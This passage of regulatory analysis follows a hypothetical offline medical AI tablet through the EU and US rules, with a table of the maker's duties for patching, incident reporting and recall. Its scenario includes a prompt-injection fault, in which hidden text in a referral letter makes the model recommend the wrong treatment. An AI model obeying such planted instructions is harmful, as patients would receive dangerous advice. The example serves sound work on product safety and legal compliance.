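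The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 would apply. Under that regulation, software that informs diagnosis generally needs approval from an independent body, and that requirement would also make the software high-risk under the AI Act. But the maker would have sold the first unit before August 2028, so the Act's high-risk rules would not apply while the design stayed the same. The Product Liability Directive would apply to every unit sold in the EU. In the United States, the USB port would probably bring the device under section 524B.

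Suppose the maker learns of two faults in 2029. Hidden text in a referral letter can make the model recommend the wrong treatment, and the model recommends a dangerous children's dose of one medicine. A new filter might detect the hidden text. It could also block answers about the medicine but couldn't supply the correct dose. The maker could add the dose to the standing instructions but would have to test whether the model used it reliably.

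| Duty | Could the maker meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plan for vulnerabilities and list the software (section 524B) | Yes |
| Make patches available for critical vulnerabilities (section 524B) | Unclear: yes if a filter stops the attack, but no if only new weights would |
| Report serious incidents (Medical Device Regulation) | Yes, once a clinic tells the maker about them |
| Collect data on the device throughout its life (Medical Device Regulation) | Unclear: complaints and logs read at service may not be enough |
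| Correct, withdraw or recall a device that breaks the rules (Medical Device Regulation) | Yes, by replacing the chip or recalling the device |
| Correct the dose in the weights of chips already sold | No |
| Disable every faulty device immediately | No, because the devices are offline |
| Supply updates needed for safety (Product Liability Directive) | Yes for the filter; unclear whether the maker also has to offer new chips |
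| Replace the model without a new approval | Unclear, but unlikely for a newly trained model |

No law in this example requires the maker to rewrite the weights or disable every device at once. But if the filter fails, the maker would probably have to replace or recall the devices to meet its general duty to correct unsafe ones. Mailing warnings and replacement chips to remote clinics could take months.

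If the company instead sold the same tablet as a general health adviser that wasn't a medical device, the Cyber Resilience Act would apply to units sold from 11 December 2027. The company would have to justify the lack of automatic updates and support the product for its expected life, but it would not have to meet the stricter medical rules on evidence and incident reporting.

The maker could settle some of the unclear points before the first sale. The FDA lets companies ask questions before they apply, so the maker could ask whether the agency would accept a filter update as a patch for a flaw in the weights. The maker could also put filter updates in a change control plan and include the cost of replacement chips in its contracts with clinics.
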